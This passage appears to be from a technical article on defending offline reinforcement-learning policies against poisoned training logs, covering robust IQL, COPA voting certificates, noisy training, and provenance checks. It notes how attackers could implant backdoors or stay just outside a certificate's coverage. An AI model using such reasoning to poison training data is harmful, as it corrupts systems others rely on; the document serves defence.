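| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

Robust IQL's largest gains came when the adversary changed the next states. On Hopper, it scored 65.7, plus or minus about 21 points over four runs, while IQL scored 1.3. On HalfCheetah, it only tied with behaviour cloning, which ignores next states; both scored 35.8. When the adversary changed Hopper's starting states instead, CQL scored 78.0 and Robust IQL 50.8.

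These attacks favour Robust IQL because they cause many large, scattered errors. The results don't show how well it would perform against small, consistent changes or an attacker who targeted its loss function.

### Voting among separately trained policies

A certificate is a proven limit on the harm from a stated number of altered records. In COPA, Wu and colleagues obtain one by dividing the log so that each record can influence only one voter:

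1. Compute a hash of each trajectory, a number that depends only on that trajectory's contents, and use it to assign the trajectory to one of u groups.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, let the policies vote and take the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects one group, so it can change at most one policy. That policy could switch its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, narrowing the lead by two votes. The chosen action therefore stays the same after K additions or removals if its lead is more than 2K votes.

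If 40 of 50 policies vote to brake and 10 vote to accelerate, braking leads by 30 votes and still wins after any 14 trajectories are added or removed. COPA counts a replacement as two changes, so this covers seven replaced trajectories. The proof doesn't depend on what the false trajectories contain. It assumes the worst case, in which each one gives the attacker full control of every policy it affects, so making the false records look more ordinary doesn't help the attacker.

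However, even if all 50 policies agree, the guarantee covers only 12 replaced trajectories, whatever the size of the log. Changing a single number counts as replacing the whole trajectory. An attacker who changes one reward in each of 13 trajectories is therefore outside the guarantee, though only 13 transitions out of a million may be false. Gong and colleagues altered 10% of the records at random, which would affect almost every trajectory in a log of 1,000-step trajectories. All 50 policies could then learn the backdoor and vote unanimously for the harmful action, which would produce the strongest possible certificate. The certificate is valid only if the attacker changed no more trajectories than it covers, and the vote can't be used to check that.

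Splitting the log into more groups would protect against more altered trajectories, but each policy would learn from less data. With 50 groups, each policy gets about 2% of the log.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the votes over several recent steps. This strengthened the guarantee in the video game Freeway, where the best action rarely changes from one step to the next, but often weakened it in the video game Breakout and in a simulated driving task.

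A stable action in each state doesn't guarantee a good total reward, since one bad action can lead to unfamiliar states. To find a lower bound on the total reward, COPA searches a tree of every run the attacker could cause by changing the votes that are close enough to flip, and takes the lowest total. The search requires discrete actions and a deterministic environment, and the tree grows exponentially with the length of the run.

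### Adding noise to the training

Liu and colleagues avoid these restrictions with differential privacy, a technique for preventing a trained model from revealing much about any one person's data. At each training step, the learner limits the size of the update that the sampled data can cause, then adds random noise. A reward of minus one million can't cause a larger update than the limit allows, and neither can a perfectly plausible forgery. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the appearance of the altered records, only on their number. In its simpler form it is

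reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−λ) × (reward without poisoning − Bη)

Both rewards are averages over the randomness of training and of the environment. B is the largest possible total reward. The number λ limits how much the attacker's changes can alter the probabilities of the possible trained policies, with a small allowance η for exceptions. If η is negligible and λ is 0.69, the guaranteed reward is half of the original. In the simplest calculation, λ is proportional to the number of altered records. If one altered record contributes 0.01, then 69 of them halve the guaranteed reward and 138 cut it to a quarter. (Liu and colleagues mostly use a more complicated calculation that gives stronger guarantees.)

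The formula also limits how much better a learner would have done on clean data, which an owner can use when a log may already be poisoned. If λ is 0.69 for the amount of poison present, training on the clean log would at most have doubled the average reward.

### What "7% of the training data" means

Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) report a guarantee that performance falls by no more than 50% when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned, compared with up to 0.008% in earlier work. The 7% figure is for the game Freeway, where the guarantee covers 7.17% of 976 trajectories, or 70. For Breakout, it covers 2.05% of 3,648 trajectories, or about 75. The percentages differ mainly because Freeway's log has fewer trajectories.

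Those figures apply to poisoning during data collection. For edits made afterwards, the same reward guarantee covers about ten times as many transitions as trajectories. If that ratio holds for Freeway, the guarantee covers about 700 of the two million transitions, or 0.035%. Several published attacks alter 1% of the transitions, which would be 20,000 in this dataset.

The comparison with COPA's 0.008% is hard to interpret. In a log of 976 trajectories, 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the figure must refer to a larger log, where one trajectory is a much smaller percentage. COPA's guarantee also covered runs of only 400 steps in Freeway, whereas the game usually runs for 2,000.

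The guarantee applies to average reward, so an individual trained policy can earn less than the guaranteed amount. It also assumes a clean environment, so it doesn't limit the damage when a backdoor's trigger appears. A separate guarantee for the action in each state could cover triggered states, but only where the policy's preference for that action is strong enough.

The 50% is relative to a policy trained with noise, which is already weaker than an ordinary one. The table shows this loss in performance for DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm. The number of trajectories is how many an attacker could alter without changing the action, averaged over the states visited.

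| Training method | Freeway reward | Trajectories | Breakout reward | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | None certified | 385.4 | None certified |
| Least noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Most noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

Training with the most noise lowers the reward by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout, whether or not anyone attacks. With another algorithm, C51, the loss in Breakout was 74%. At similar rewards, noisy training tolerated almost six times as many altered trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. On HalfCheetah, where COPA can't be used because the actions are continuous, training with the most noise lowered IQL's reward from 96.5 to 83.4.

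### Checking where the data came from

An owner who controls how the log is stored can avoid much of this drawback. A hash acts as a fingerprint of a file, and changing even one digit of the file changes the hash. If the owner hashes each record as the robot produces it and keeps the hashes where an attacker can't change them, comparing them later with fresh hashes of the log will expose any edited record, even one where only a speed changed from 2.00 to 2.09. No statistical detector could match this, but the comparison proves only that a record hasn't changed since the owner first hashed it.

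Legitimate processing, such as converting units or removing duplicates, also changes the hashes, so the owner can keep the original log, repeat the processing and compare the results.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the record, since only someone with the secret key can produce it. It doesn't prevent an attacker from deleting records, which can also harm the learner, as Zhou and colleagues showed with rare sequences. If each signed record contains a serial number, gaps in the numbering reveal deletions.

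When part of the data is trustworthy, a learner can use it to judge the rest. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes a method that trains a classifier to distinguish a small, vetted reference set from the suspect log. Trajectories that resemble the reference set then get more weight when the learner imitates the log. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a trajectory a 10% chance of coming from the reference set, a standard formula sets its weight at 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The method requires no knowledge of how the attacker altered the data. But a corrupted trajectory that closely resembles the reference set keeps its weight, and a genuine trajectory that contains a mistake may lose most of its weight if the reference set has no such mistakes.

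Pandian (2026), in *dataRLsec*, proposes combining this method with hash verification, partly with falsified medical records in mind. Hashes can reveal edits to stored files, while reweighting might reduce the influence of bad data that entered before anyone computed a hash.

The owner can also collect new data where the log looks suspicious, as in the earlier example of a rarely logged action with high rewards. A mismatch between the new data and the log doesn't prove tampering, since the robot's motors may have worn out after the log was recorded. Repeating a suspicious action can also be dangerous.

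| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record is the same as when the owner computed the hash | That the record was true at that time |
| Signature | Someone with the secret key approved the record | That the signer's data were true |
| Trusted reference subset | The suspect data resemble vetted data | That similar records are honest |
| New data | How the environment responds now | Who altered the old records, if anyone did |

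None of these measures helps if the data were false when recorded and the source of the error is still there. If an attacker controls the robot's speedometer, the robot will hash and sign the false speeds as if they were correct. Reference data and new trials will contain the same error unless the owner measures the speed with a different instrument.

Provenance can also refer to the history of a trained model. *ORL-AUDITOR* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a suspect model was trained on a particular dataset, for example in breach of its licence. The method trains several models on that dataset, and also trains a separate network to predict the total reward following each state and action. It then gives the suspect model states from the dataset and checks whether the predicted rewards for its actions fall within the range for the models known to be trained on that dataset. The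 test was more than 95% accurate, with a false positive rate below 2.88%. It could help a buyer find out whether a model was trained on a log already known to be poisoned, but it doesn't test whether the log's records are true.
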